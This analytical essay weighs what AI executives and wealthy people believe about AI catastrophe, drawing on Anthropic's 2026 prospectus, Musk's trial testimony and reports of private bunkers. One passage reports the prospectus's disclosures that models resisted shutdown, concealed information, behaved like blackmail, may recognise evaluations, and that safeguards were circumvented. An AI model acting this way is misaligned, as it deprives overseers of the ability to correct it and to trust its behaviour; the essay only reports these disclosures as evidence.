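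The post is good evidence that Hubinger believes what he wrote, but much weaker evidence of what the company believes. Anthropic's position appears in a document that its lawyers, directors and bankers all had to approve.

### Anthropic's prospectus

A company that wants to sell shares to the American public must first file a registration statement with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal market regulator. The main part of the statement is a prospectus for investors. Anthropic published its filing on 26 October 2026 and listed its shares on 19 November. The shares sold for $83 and closed their first day 17% higher (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*).

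Risk factors fill 93 of the 335 pages in Anthropic's SEC filing. In the most quoted sentence, Anthropic wrote that people inside the company, and researchers, regulators and others outside it, had raised concerns about "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" from sufficiently advanced AI. The concerns apply to systems without proper safeguards, oversight and security, and especially to any that people misuse or weaponise or that are highly autonomous. ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026) quotes the sentence in full.

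In other, more specific passages, Anthropic wrote that its models had tried to resist shutdown and conceal information, and behaved in ways "resembling blackmail". According to Wang and Soni, who read a draft for Reuters in September, it also told investors that models may recognise when it is evaluating them, which makes their safety harder to judge. Anthropic's models now write much of its code and carry out some of its safety research, and the company acknowledged that a misaligned model could undermine that work. It also doubted that the whole insurance industry could cover a catastrophic AI incident.

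Most of this appears alongside ordinary business risks, such as losing key staff, running short of computing power or facing local opposition to data centres. In CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, Jay Ritter, who studies stock market listings at the University of Florida, says such long lists are common. But Wang and Soni write that few companies, if any, have told investors that their technology could cause human extinction. Anthropic's warning about extinction is therefore more informative than the length of its list.

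### Why lawyers disclose remote risks

SEC rules require a company to discuss the material factors that make its shares a risky investment. A fact is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. The Supreme Court held in *Basic v. Levinson* (1988) that the materiality of an event that may never happen depends on both its probability and its size. An improbable disaster can therefore be material if it is big enough.

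The penalties encourage lawyers to include almost everything. Under the Securities Act of 1933, investors can sue over a registration statement that contains a materially false statement or leaves out something needed to make it accurate, without proving that the company meant to deceive them. The directors and the banks selling the shares can also be liable, unless they show they investigated carefully.

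Suppose an AI system causes a disaster that kills thousands, and Anthropic's shares fall from $83 to $60. The buyers of 980 million shares would lose about $22.5 billion. If leaving out one warning added a one-in-10,000 chance that Anthropic would have to repay them, the omission would cost it $2.25 million on average. A lawyer can write the warning in an afternoon. She would include it even if she privately thought the disaster was absurd, so its presence is very weak evidence of how likely anyone at the company thinks such a disaster is.

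This argument works only for disasters that leave survivors. Nobody could sue after extinction, so fear of lawsuits gives a company no direct reason to mention it. Amodei and Hubinger had both spoken publicly about catastrophe, so Anthropic's lawyers probably worried that after a smaller accident, investors could ask why the prospectus left out a risk the company's own leaders kept raising.

The same worry helps to explain why the sentence gives no probability. SEC rules don't require one. If the company had written 1%, a plaintiff could have produced Hubinger's post and asked why investors were given a number a tenth of his. If it had written 10%, many buyers would have backed out. The company's thousands of employees also disagree with one another, so there may be no single estimate to report, whereas the phrase "concerns have been raised" is true whatever the right number is.

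Lawyers also choose verb tenses carefully, because courts have let investors sue companies for describing something as a mere possibility when it had already happened. Anthropic wrote that its safeguards "have been and may in the future again be circumvented", and that its models already "have demonstrated" capabilities that could help people develop chemical or biological weapons. These passages are better evidence about AI than the extinction sentence, because anyone can compare them with test results and incident reports.

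Before Anthropic's IPO filing came out, State of AI predicted that the company would describe catastrophe in terms of regulation, reputation and liability. The prediction was about half right. Anthropic referred to existential risks directly, but it also said that a serious accident at any AI company could bring a public backlash and new regulations that "could adversely affect our business", according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, complains that the company wrote little about risks to people other than investors. The complaint is reasonable as a criticism of securities law, which exists to protect people who buy shares.

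Investors seem to read the warnings the same way. Trevor Noren of Sage Road Research told the Los Angeles Times (*Anthropic warns of AI’s ‘existential risk’ to humans in its IPO filing*, 2026) that the more immediate question was whether badly behaved models would stop AI companies from growing.

### SpaceX's prospectus

SpaceX, which owns xAI, went public in June 2026. Risk factors took up about 38 of the 277 pages in the main body of its prospectus, or 14%. In the September draft of Anthropic's prospectus, they took up about 80 of 261 pages, or 31%. Part of the difference must arise because SpaceX also has to describe its rocket and satellite internet businesses.

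The page counts don't show whether SpaceX warned its investors about extinction, and Wang and Soni's general remark about other companies is too vague to settle the question. The prospectus's wording would be worth comparing with what Musk told a court in April, that AI could kill everyone. That warning suited his case but might have put off buyers of SpaceX shares in June. If the prospectus left it out, the different audience would be a more likely reason than a change of mind.

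### Musk under oath

Musk helped found OpenAI as a non-profit in 2015 and later sued it, alleging that it had abandoned that purpose. When the trial opened in Oakland, California, in April 2026, he told the court that AI "could kill us all", according to NDTV Profit's *Elon Musk's Big Warning*. He repeatedly compared the worst outcome with the *Terminator* films. SFist's *In OpenAI Trial, Elon Musk Really Wants Jury to Know* (2026) reports that the judge eventually said "It's enough" and told him that the jury had understood.

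An oath does little to make a forecast more credible. To commit perjury, a witness has to say something he knows to be false about a matter relevant to the case. Nobody could prove that Musk knew AI could not kill everyone, and Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers had already ruled that the dangers of AI were not on trial. Musk also had a reason to stress those dangers, because the more dangerous AI seemed, the worse it would look for OpenAI to have given up a charitable mission to develop it safely.

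Out of the jury's hearing, the judge pointed out that Musk was building a rival AI company despite the dangers he described, according to AP's *Worries about AI’s risks to humanity loom over the trial* (2026).

Oaths are more useful for claims about the past. Musk testified that Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, called him a "speciesist" in 2015 for worrying that AI might wipe out humanity. Geo News' *Elon Musk warns of ‘apocalyptic’ AI risks in OpenAI trial* reports that, by Musk's account, Page thought this would be fine as long as AI survived. If that is accurate, Page wasn't calm because he thought the risk was low. But Musk was describing a rival, and the story helped him explain why he had founded OpenAI.

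Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, who now runs a competing company, also testified under oath. She said Altman had told her that OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a model to skip an internal safety review, and that she did not believe him (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting*). Even if she is right, someone might skip a review because he thinks that particular model is harmless, whatever he expects from later ones. The jury rejected Musk's suit in May (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*).

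### Private messages

Lawsuits also reveal messages that people didn't expect the public to read. The reported texts between Zuckerberg and Musk are about a leaked letter, Musk's work for the government and a possible joint bid for OpenAI's assets. None of them is about the danger of AI, but this is weak evidence of indifference because the lawyers were looking for messages about a corporate dispute.

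Older emails from the same litigation are more revealing, and show that the founders were worried in private as well as in public. In May 2015 Altman told Musk he had been wondering "whether it's possible to stop humanity from developing AI". He thought it almost certainly wasn't, and that someone other than Google should therefore develop it first. In 2017 two other founders, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, wrote to Musk that they wanted to avoid a dictatorship built on AI, including one run by him. These emails give no probabilities, and the one from 2017 is about a person using AI to take power rather than about extinction.

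### Whether the warnings are marketing

People suspected AI companies of talking up the danger for their own benefit before Coxon resigned. The investor David Sacks has long accused Anthropic of using safety fears for political advantage. Max Tegmark, who wants much tighter controls, accuses Anthropic's leaders of warning about self-improving AI in public while presenting it to investors as a competitive advantage, according to Direct Message News' *Anthropic's prospectus warns of “existential risks to humanity”* (2026). Anthropic does court business customers by emphasising safety.

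Statements made before the speaker had an AI company to promote are good evidence of sincere belief. Musk called AI humanity's "biggest existential threat" in 2014, before OpenAI existed and nine years before he launched xAI. In February 2015, Altman described superhuman AI as probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. His statement is weaker evidence, because he was discussing a new laboratory with Musk three months later. That June he said AI would "probably, most likely, sort of lead to the end of the world", but that there would be great companies in the meantime.

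Most other executives with AI to sell play down fears about it, which would be surprising if fear helped sales. In 2016 Mark Zuckerberg called fear of an AI takeover "more hysterical" than valid, and Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells most AI chips, has compared AI to a microwave oven.

The warnings have also exposed Anthropic to political and legal risk. Anthropic told investors in its prospectus that its views on safety could lead to investigations, lost government contracts and visa trouble for its staff, according to Newsbeast's *Η Anthropic εισάγεται στο χρηματιστήριο και προειδοποιεί τους επενδυτές*. Senator Elizabeth Warren cited the sentence about extinction when she demanded more scrutiny of the listing. Advocacy groups are suing Anthropic and other developers for knowingly building models capable of catastrophic harm, and years of public warnings could help the groups prove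 that the developers knew of the danger.

Hubinger's post fits the marketing theory worst. A company selling itself on safety would want customers to hear that AI is dangerous and that the company knows how to control it. Hubinger told them that Anthropic had no plan yet for doing so. Marketing may explain how prominently Anthropic displays its fears, but it doesn't explain their origin well.

### Whether leaders understate what they believe

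Altman's change of tone is the best evidence that executives understate the risk in public. In 2023 he spoke of "lights out for all of us" and asked the Senate for federal licensing of AI. By 2025 he was calling the future manageable and telling lawmakers that requiring government approval would be "disastrous". Over the same period OpenAI became far more valuable, so he had more to lose from frightening people.

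He may also have changed his mind. His early remarks predate modern language models, and someone who feared an uncontrollable machine in 2015 could honestly have found ChatGPT reassuring. But OpenAI still described the risks of superintelligence as "potentially catastrophic" in November 2025.

Amodei's public estimates, by contrast, show no sign of softening as the stakes rose. His estimate was 10% to 25% in 2023 and 25% in 2025, although Anthropic had grown enormously in between. On the day Anthropic went public, he named loss of control among his concerns and promised to take "as long as is necessary" over safety, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. He may privately believe something worse.

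The journalist Cade Metz reports that Zuckerberg invited Musk to a meeting in 2014 to persuade him to tone down his warnings, partly because Zuckerberg didn't want lawmakers to think that companies like Facebook were endangering the world. This doesn't show whether Zuckerberg privately shared Musk's fears, because an executive would do the same whether he was hiding such fears or sincerely thought they were nonsense.

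Anthropic's prospectus discusses the risk more cautiously than its staff do. Mowshowitz objects that the company mentions existential risk only briefly, in the passive voice, and plays down the danger. The phrase "Concerns have been raised" does let Anthropic report a belief without adopting it. But lawyers would have insisted on similar caution whether the directors put the risk at 1% or 30%, so the wording can't show which estimate they held.

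Earlier drafts could show whether Hubinger influenced that sentence. Anthropic submitted its first draft confidentially on 1 June, three months before his post, and companies that file this way normally have to release their drafts before they market the shares. If the June draft already mentioned concerns "within our organization", the company had decided to disclose them without any public pressure from him. If the phrase appeared only after September, his post may have pressured the company into adding it.

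## What wealthy people have built, bought and said about it

Evidence about private shelters is much thinner than the evidence in a prospectus, which lawyers check line by line before publication, because shelter owners seldom discuss them and often forbid their builders to. Reporters have found some planning documents and collected a few remarks from owners. The rest is mostly hearsay and claims by companies that sell bunkers, and news stories tend to mix these sources together.

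The table lists the best-documented cases. Most of them began before November 2022, when the release of ChatGPT started the current AI boom.

| Person | Preparation | Date | Danger the person named | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peter Thiel, investor | New Zealand citizenship and land | Citizen since 2011 | None on record here; a friend's plan mentioned a pandemic | Official decisions |
| Mark Zuckerberg, Meta | Underground shelter on a Hawaiian estate | Estate from about 2014, shelter reported in 2023 | Hurricanes | Planning documents and his own remarks |
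| Steve Huffman, Reddit | Eye surgery, motorcycles, guns, food | Surgery in 2015 | Temporary collapse of government | His own remarks |
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | Guns, gold, medicine, gas masks, land in Big Sur | By October 2016 | A synthetic virus, then an attack by AI or a nuclear war | His own remarks |
| Antonio García Martínez, formerly of Facebook | Five acres on an island, generators, ammunition | 2016 | Political breakdown | His own remarks |
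| Ilya Sutskever, then of OpenAI | Proposed a bunker for staff | 2023 | Governments that would covet the technology | People who heard him |
| James Norris, campaigner for controls on AI | A "survival sanctuary" in Southeast Asia | Unknown | Advanced AI | His own account |

### Zuckerberg's shelter on Kauai

In December 2023, Wired published details from planning documents for Zuckerberg's estate on the island of Kauai. *THE BUNKER CLASS* (Stacy, 2026) repeats the main figures. The plans included an underground shelter of 5,000 square feet (about 460 square metres) with its own energy and food supplies and a metal door filled with concrete. The often-quoted cost of $270 million is for the whole 1,400-acre estate, which has more than a dozen buildings, and the shelter's own cost is not public. Two mansions on the estate together cover 57,000 square feet, more than ten times the shelter's floor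 area.

When an interviewer asked Zuckerberg in 2024 whether he was building a doomsday bunker, he gave a flat "no", according to the BBC's *Tech billionaires seem to be doom prepping. Should we all be worried?* In December 2024 he told Bloomberg that the space was like a basement, with storage and "a hurricane shelter or whatever", and that the story had been "blown out of proportion". Those remarks appear in a Business Insider article that SarkariForms reposted.

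Hurricanes are a believable reason to build a shelter on Kauai. Hurricane Iniki destroyed more than a thousand homes there in 1992 and left some residents without electricity for weeks, so even a household with modest fears might want its own power and food. Both would also be useful in a war or a pandemic. Zuckerberg may have had several dangers in mind, though he didn't mention AI in his remarks to Bloomberg.

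Zuckerberg's builders had to sign non-disclosure agreements, and a six-foot wall hid the work from a nearby road. The secrecy encouraged darker theories, some of them from the workers themselves, who were guessing at their employer's motives. But someone as famous as Zuckerberg has good reason to hide the layout of his home from burglars and stalkers, whatever he has built under it.

Work on the estate reportedly began in 2014, a year before Altman and others founded OpenAI. It's unclear when Zuckerberg decided to add the shelter. He has kept expanding the estate during the AI boom, and Wired reported in July 2025 that he had bought another 962 acres across from the compound. The evidence for other famous owners is far weaker. Smith (2024) names Bill Gates and Elon Musk among billionaires with underground refuges, but says the spaces beneath Gates's homes are only rumoured.

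### Thiel and New Zealand

Thiel, who co-founded PayPal and the data company Palantir, became a New Zealand citizen in 2011 although he had spent only 12 days in the country, RTÉ reported. He later planned a partly buried complex near Wānaka in the South Island. The authorities refused permission in 2022 because the complex would have harmed a protected landscape, according to *Como os bilionários da tecnologia estão se preparando* (2026), a survey of such projects by the Brazilian magazine Exame. Burying part of a building can protect its occupants, but architects also do it to make a building less conspicuous, which would have been sensible in a protected landscape.

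Harrison Dupré (2025) writes in *Numerous Billionaires Preparing for End of Society* that Thiel intends to flee to New Zealand if society collapses. The usual support for this claim is a New Yorker profile of Altman from October 2016, which reported that his backup plan for a pandemic was to fly with Thiel to Thiel's house in New Zealand. The profile is decent evidence of Altman's intentions, but only hearsay about Thiel's.

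A pandemic came less than four years later, and in March 2020 New Zealand closed its border to almost everyone except citizens and residents. Thiel could still have entered, but Altman would probably have needed an exemption. New Zealand then kept the virus out for so long that its reputation as a refuge grew among the rich.

Other buyers of property in New Zealand may not be preparing for a disaster, or may prefer not to say that they are. A luxury estate agent told CNN that none of his clients said they were preparing for the end of the world, according to NZEdge's *Inside the Billionaire Doomsday Business Plan*. Reid Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn, has claimed that among his peers, buying a house in New Zealand is "kind of a wink, wink, say no more". If he is right, the clients' silence doesn't show whether they are preparing.

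### The survivalists Evan Osnos interviewed

Hoffman made that remark to Evan Osnos, whose January 2017 New Yorker article is the source of many later stories about preparation in Silicon Valley. In Fresh Air's *Why Some Silicon Valley Tech Executives Are Bunkering Down For Doomsday*, Osnos said that the chief executive of a technology company happened to sit next to him on a plane and suggested that he look into survivalism. He then sought out people who were preparing, so his interviews are a good guide to what they fear but can't show how common such people are.

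Steve Huffman, who runs the discussion site Reddit, worried about a temporary collapse of the government and its institutions. He had laser eye surgery in 2015 because a person who depends on glasses or contact lenses would be in trouble if deliveries stopped. He also bought motorcycles to get out of the city, along with guns, ammunition and food. Yishan Wong, who ran Reddit before him, had eye surgery for the same reason, according to a Fox News summary of the article. The surgery typically costs a few thousand dollars and is useful in daily life even if no collapse happens.

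García Martínez bought his island land during the 2016 presidential campaign because he thought Americans were losing the shared beliefs that held the country together. Justin Kan, a co-founder of the streaming site Twitch, described a call from a friend at a hedge fund after Donald Trump's election. The friend reasoned that if Trump turned out to be a dictator, a home abroad would be extremely valuable. Either precaution could make sense to someone who thought disaster unlikely. Wong wrote that the technology industry's survivalists generally see collapse as unlikely but very bad, and spend a small fraction of their wealth as a hedge against it.

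Other people told Osnos they worried about pandemics, an earthquake on the San Andreas fault, and failures of the internet or the electric grid. AI came up too, mostly as a threat to jobs. His interviewees feared that people who lost their work to driverless lorries and similar machines would turn on those who built them. Max Levchin, another co-founder of PayPal, called this fear of "the pitchforks". In that scenario AI does what its makers want, and the danger comes from other humans.

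Levchin disliked the trend. When acquaintances described their plans for the apocalypse, he asked how much they had given to their local homeless shelter. Stewart Brand, who published the *Whole Earth Catalog*, tried survivalism in the 1970s but gave it up, deciding it was strange to go around believing that the world was about to end. He told Osnos that over the following years he became more impressed by examples of resilience than of frailty.

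### Altman's supplies and basements

In 2016 Altman, who then ran the start-up funder Y Combinator, told a group of entrepreneurs that he prepared "for survival", according to a New Yorker profile excerpted in SFist (2016). He said researchers in the Netherlands had made bird flu more contagious, so the chance that someone would release a lethal synthetic virus in the next twenty years was now "nonzero". The other most popular scenarios among his friends, he said, were an attack by AI and a nuclear war over scarce resources. He listed his preparations as guns, gold, potassium iodide, antibiotics, batteries, water, gas masks and a patch of land in Big Sur, on the Californian coast, that he could fly to.

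Two of the supplies seem intended for particular dangers. Potassium iodide protects the thyroid from radioactive iodine, so it would help in a nuclear war, and the gas masks would help in a chemical or biological attack. Batteries, water and remote land would be useful in almost any emergency, possibly including one caused by AI, but nothing on the list is specific to AI.

When Business Insider asked him about it that month, he said that such equipment appealed to "little boy survival fantasies", and that he kept it for fun and didn't expect to use it. He also said Big Sur was his favourite place in the world. He thought most of his friends didn't expect the world to end, but saw "some tiny amount of tail risk worth planning for".

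He may have been embarrassed and played down a serious worry. But if AI had been his main reason for storing gas masks, he would have had little reason to hide it in 2016, because he had already said in public in 2015 that AI would probably lead to the end of the world.

In October 2023, Joanna Stern of the Wall Street Journal asked Altman on stage whether AI worried him enough to have a bunker. He said no, but added that he had "structures". He found the question ridiculous because, as Business Insider quoted him, "none of this is gonna help if AGI goes wrong". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do any intellectual task a person can. The remark is unusually useful because Altman was describing the limits of his own preparations.

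Two years later Altman told the podcaster Theo Von that he had "underground, concrete, heavy, reinforced basements", but nothing he would call a bunker. He and Zuckerberg both seem to object mainly to the word. Many people would call a reinforced concrete basement with supplies a bunker, so we can learn little from the denials about what either man has built.

Journalists have since presented Altman's 2016 list as evidence that he fears AI. Harrison Dupré wrote in 2025 that Altman had guns, gold and property for "AI-inflicted armageddon", and quoted the New Yorker passage without its first half, where Altman mentions the virus first. A commentary on the website of the Texas television station KVIA used the same quotation and said he had a "coastal California bunker", although he had mentioned only land. In November 2026 the Russian business daily RBC repeated the ten-year-old description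 in the present tense, reporting that he was stocking up on weapons, gold and medicine.

### A bunker before AGI

Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, connected a bunker with advanced AI more directly when he told his team in 2023, "We're definitely going to build a bunker before we release AGI." The journalist Karen Hao interviewed about 90 current and former employees for her 2025 book *Empire of AI*, which attributes the remark to people who were present. Neither Sutskever nor OpenAI had answered questions from Hetzner and Ivanova (2025) by the time they published *OpenAI ex-chief scientist planned for a doomsday bunker*, which describes the passage.

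He explained that AGI would be so powerful that governments around the world would want it badly, and the scientists who had made it would need protection. He was imagining a world in which AGI works, governments still exist, and people might kidnap or attack the researchers. A guarded building could plausibly help protect them. He assured the team that going into the bunker would be optional. That sounds like a joke, but the witnesses evidently thought the plan was worth remembering.

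One researcher who was there understood it differently, telling Hao that Sutskever was among those who believed AGI would bring about a rapture, "literally a rapture". Christians use the word for the moment when God takes believers up to heaven, so the researcher was probably describing an expectation that AGI would transform the world beyond recognition. That isn't the same as expecting AGI to kill everyone, and it doesn't explain what the bunker was for, so Sutskever's own reason is a better guide to its purpose.

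Sutskever's remark was about a future building for OpenAI's staff, and there is no sign that the company built it. Yet according to the headline of dev.ua's *Technobillionaires Prepare for the Apocalypse*, Zuckerberg, Hoffman and Sutskever are all building personal shelters in anticipation of AGI. Zuckerberg had spoken of hurricanes, and Hoffman had mainly estimated how many other people owned a refuge.

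James Norris, who is much less famous, is the clearest case of someone preparing for AI itself. He has built what he calls a survival sanctuary in Southeast Asia because AGI frightens him, according to Holistic News' *Are They Warning Us, or Selling Fear?* He also wants a global organisation to halt advanced AI until its developers can prove it safe. His public campaign makes his stated motive easier to believe, but he also sells help to people who want similar places, so publicity about AI and survival is good for his business. The sanctuary's exact location is secret, so outsiders can't easily check how elaborate it is.

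### Hoffman's "more than 50%"

The best-known statistic about preparation comes from the 2017 article that reported Huffman's eye surgery. Osnos asked Hoffman what share of his fellow Silicon Valley billionaires had "apocalypse insurance", meaning a hideaway in the United States or abroad, and Hoffman guessed "fifty-plus percent". He compared the decision to buying a holiday home. The owner gets both somewhere pleasant to stay and a "safety blanket for this thing that scares me".

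Hoffman knows many rich people in the industry, so his impression has some value. But he had not counted anything, and he would have had to guess what his friends owned and why. The definition was also so loose that the figure could easily have been higher, since most billionaires own several homes and almost any of them could serve as a refuge. If he had meant only people who had built an underground shelter, his answer might have been 5%.

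Press coverage began dropping the qualifications immediately. In January 2017, Business Insider's *Silicon Valley billionaires are preparing for the apocalypse* gave "an underground bunker" as its example of the insurance that more than half had bought. It also reported that Hoffman linked some of the preparation to fear of a public backlash as AI replaced workers, so he wasn't describing a fear of extinction there either.

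In September 2026, nearly ten years later, Stacy and Exame repeated the estimate in articles about current bunker building. Exame mentioned the comparison with a holiday home and explained that a discreet house in another country would count. But it placed the figure a few paragraphs after the warnings from Anthropic staff, where a reader could easily mistake it for a recent finding about people who fear AI. Hoffman gave the estimate almost six years before ChatGPT came out, and nobody seems to have asked him to update it.

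### Rushkoff's five investors

Douglas Rushkoff, a writer on technology and culture, first described in 2018 his meeting with wealthy survivalists, which opens his 2022 book *Survival of the Richest*. He had travelled to a desert resort to give a paid talk about the future of technology. *Step this way and escape the apocalypse* describes his audience as five men from technology investing and hedge funds, at least two of them billionaires. They asked whether New Zealand or Alaska would suffer less from climate change, whether global warming or biological warfare was the greater threat, and how long they should plan to survive without outside help. One of them, the head of a brokerage, said his underground bunker was nearly finished and asked how he could keep control of his guards.

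Rushkoff has never named the men, and no one else who was there has publicly confirmed the conversation. He is also a fierce critic of such people, and the scene suits his argument well. This doesn't mean he invented it. The men's questions resemble what Osnos heard from named people a year earlier, which makes the account more credible, though the men may have read Osnos.

Even if every detail is accurate, the men were mostly asking a speaker for his opinion, and only the head of the brokerage is said to have built anything. Rushkoff reports that wealthy survivalists use "The Event" for whatever disaster comes. His examples are environmental collapse, unrest, a nuclear explosion, a solar storm, a virus and a malicious computer hack, but not superintelligent AI. Robots came up at the meeting as possible guards, in case human guards turned on their employer.

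Rushkoff's story has grown as others retold it. The introduction to Baxter's *Apocalypse now?* describes him arriving at a desert conference for the ultra-rich and says the world's elite are convinced that The Event is coming. His story involves five men at a table, which is weak evidence for a claim about the world's elite.

### What bunker sellers claim

Companies that sell bunkers are the main source for claims that demand is soaring, and they profit when people believe it. Their customers usually want secrecy, so reporters can rarely check the sales. Ron Hubbard, who owns the Texas company Atlas Survival Shelters, said that inquiries had risen tenfold since the United States and Israel went to war with Iran in 2026. He also claimed that two senior members of Trump's cabinet were clients. Both claims appear in Vesti.bg's Bulgarian article *„Оцеляването на най-богатите“* (2026), which also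 quotes him as saying that sales jumped after the November midterm elections because conservatives like him felt they had lost their country.

People can inquire without buying, and a tenfold rise could mean an increase from two calls a day to 20. Exame likewise reports that manufacturers have seen peaks in demand of up to 1,000%, but that percentage is hard to interpret without knowing how many bunkers it represents. Clyde Scott, the spokesman for Rising S, another Texas company, did give numbers, telling Business Insider in 2021 that customers had commissioned 232 of its high-end bunkers, 200 of them in the previous five years.

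If he was right, Rising S grew rapidly, from about six such bunkers a year to 40, but all of that growth came before ChatGPT. The world has more than 60 million millionaires, according to Exame, so even if a different millionaire had bought each of the 232 bunkers, the buyers would be only about one in 260,000. Other companies sell bunkers too, but they would need to sell a great many for buyers to be more than a tiny share of millionaires.

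Sellers mostly attribute their sales to war and political unrest. Mendoza (2024), in *Sales of nuclear bunkers are soaring right now*, links a surge in late 2024 to fear of nuclear attack, even though experts told her the bunkers would be nearly useless in a blast. Exame cites a market research firm that expects growth because of geopolitical instability, climate disasters and the rising number of rich people. Exame also lists AI among the reasons billionaires prepare, but its evidence is the September warnings, not anything a buyer said.

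Brochures can also make the trade look larger than it is. The Czech company Oppidum lists shelters from €7.5 million to $40 million, the most expensive with a decompression chamber and an art vault, but these are only asking prices. The American firm Vivos advertises 575 units at xPoint, a former army munitions depot in South Dakota, but that is the number of old storage bunkers on the site, occupied or not.

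The Survival Condo Project in Kansas is better documented because Osnos spent a night there. Its developer, Larry Hall, spent about $20 million converting a missile silo into underground flats with room for 75 people. He charged about $3 million for a full floor and said he had sold every unit except his own. Osnos could confirm that the building exists, but the claim about sales comes from Hall.

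Some people who buy bunkers aren't preparing for a disaster. Bradley Garrett, who studies the trade, says in 99% Invisible's *The Doom Boom* that many people who want old government bunkers plan to use them for data servers, mushroom farms or wine. The word "bunker" can also be misleading. In 2023, Jeff Bezos bought two mansions on an island in Miami nicknamed the "billionaire bunker", which is a rich neighbourhood with a golf course and its own police.

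### How many have prepared

The German news magazine Der Spiegel put the technology billionaires on its cover on 27 November 2026, and the European press quickly reported on the article. UA.News' *Tech Billionaires Are Shaping a New World Order* highlighted Zuckerberg's bunker of roughly 460 square metres, which is Wired's 2023 figure converted from square feet. Omni's *AI-miljardärer tycks vänta på jordens undergång*, a Swedish summary, included California Forever, a city for 400,000 people that Marc Andreessen is backing, though a city that size seems an unlikely place to hide from the collapse of society.

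The fullest summary, Life.ru's *Spiegel раскрыл, как «ИИ-князья» из Кремниевой долины готовятся к апокалипсису* (2026), also mostly retells older cases. It adds that AI companies have modelled a mass cyberattack, but a company can do that to protect its customers, so the modelling isn't evidence about its executives' homes. RBC claimed in its headline on the same Spiegel report that Zuckerberg, Altman and Musk were preparing for a possible end of civilisation "because of AI". In these accounts, none of the three gives AI as the main reason for anything he has built or bought.

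No reliable figure exists for the share of very wealthy people who have prepared for a disaster. No register lists private shelters, owners can buy land through companies with unfamiliar names, and the people most serious about hiding would be the hardest to count. The seven people in the table aren't a representative sample, and some of them aren't billionaires. Forbes counts more than 3,000 billionaires worldwide. The share with a purpose-built shelter could be 2% or 20%, and if a holiday home in a quiet country counts as preparation, the share who have prepared could be nearly 100%.

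## Whether a shelter reveals its owner's estimate of the risk

A single shelter might reveal what its owner expects, even if nobody can count the shelters. Journalists often assume it does. The News International's *Are Silicon Valley elites bracing for AI disasters?* concludes that the rich must see themselves as at risk, since so many of them are building refuges, and the BBC asks whether they are preparing for "some other catastrophic event the rest of us have yet to know about".

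There is a good case that a shelter reveals its owner's estimate of the risk. Building one takes money, permits and years of work, far more than answering a question on a podcast. The head of an AI company may see alarming test results months before the public does and be unable to discuss them because of shareholders, lawyers or the White House, but can still build a shelter at home. Secrecy also suggests that owners aren't building shelters for show. Chief executives at Yale's meetings were franker in anonymous polls than in front of each other, so what rich people do privately might be a better guide to their beliefs than what they say.

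Economists who study beliefs also prefer to look at conduct. In *Do bets reveal beliefs?*, Baccelli (2017) explains that they infer a person's beliefs from choices partly to make sure the person is ready to act on them. If a billionaire puts the risk at 20% but would never spend a dollar because of it, it's fair to wonder what the 20% means.

A purpose-built shelter is decent evidence that its owner thinks some disaster is possible and that a shelter might help. Whether it also shows that the owner thinks disaster is likely depends on how probable a disaster would have to seem before someone bought a shelter.

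### The lowest probability that would justify buying

A calculation in dollars, like the one for the flood barrier, doesn't work well here, because the owner's life is at stake and a dollar matters much less to a billionaire than to most people. Economists often account for the difference in wealth by assuming logarithmic utility, under which losing a given percentage of one's money reduces utility by the same amount at any level of wealth. A 1% loss reduces utility by about 0.01, whether it is $5,000 for a household with $500,000 or $2 billion for someone with $200 billion.

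Suppose a disaster would kill the owner without a shelter. Let *p* be the owner's probability of that disaster, *s* the chance that the shelter would save them, and *L* the value of staying alive, in units of utility. Let *c* be the shelter's cost and *W* the owner's wealth. Paying for it costs −ln(1 − *c*/*W*) units, which is close to *c*/*W* when the shelter takes only a small share of the fortune. The owner therefore gains by buying if, roughly,

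*p* × *s* × *L* > *c*/*W*

This means that *p* must be greater than *c*/(*W* × *s* × *L*).

Research on the extra pay people accept for dangerous work can provide a value for *L*. Suppose 10,000 workers each want an extra $740 a year to do a job that adds a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying. Together they receive $7.4 million, and on average one of them dies, so economists say that the value of a statistical life is $7.4 million. *Population and Welfare* (Adhami, Bils and colleagues, 2025) starts from that figure, which the US Environmental Protection Agency uses, in 2006 prices. A middle-aged American had about 40 years left to live, so each year was worth $185,000, or 4.87 times the $38,000 that the average American consumed in a year. With logarithmic utility, this makes a year of life worth about 5 units.

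The formula can use the value of one year because both sides grow with the number of years left. Someone who gives up a tenth of their fortune has a tenth less to spend in every remaining year, and someone the shelter saves lives through all of those years.

Other sources give values for *L* of the same order. The US Department of Transportation valued a statistical life at $13.2 million in 2023, when Americans consumed about $56,000 each, which makes *L* about 6. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) assumes that a healthy year is worth only 2 units.

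If *s* is 0.1 and *L* is 5, spending $270 million, the reported price of Zuckerberg's estate, from a $200 billion fortune implies only that the buyer puts the probability of disaster, *p*, above about 0.27%. That is about one chance in 11,000 per year if the buyer expects to keep the estate for 30 years. Spending $10 million on a shelter from the same fortune implies a *p* above about 0.01%. But a household that spends $50,000 of its $500,000 on a shelter must put *p* at about 20% for the purchase to make sense.

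| Purchase | Share of wealth | Lowest *p* if *s* = 0.1 and *L* = 5 | If *s* = 0.1 and *L* = 2 | If *s* = 0.01 and *L* = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $270 million estate from $200 billion | 0.135% | 0.27% | 0.68% | 2.7% |
| $10 million shelter from $200 billion | 0.005% | 0.01% | 0.025% | 0.1% |
| $50,000 shelter from $500,000 | 10% | 20% | 50% | No probability is high enough |

The household's cheap shelter is far better evidence of fear than the billionaire's expensive one, so newspapers are wrong to treat a price in the hundreds of millions as a sign of terror. As with the flood barrier, all of these figures are lower bounds.

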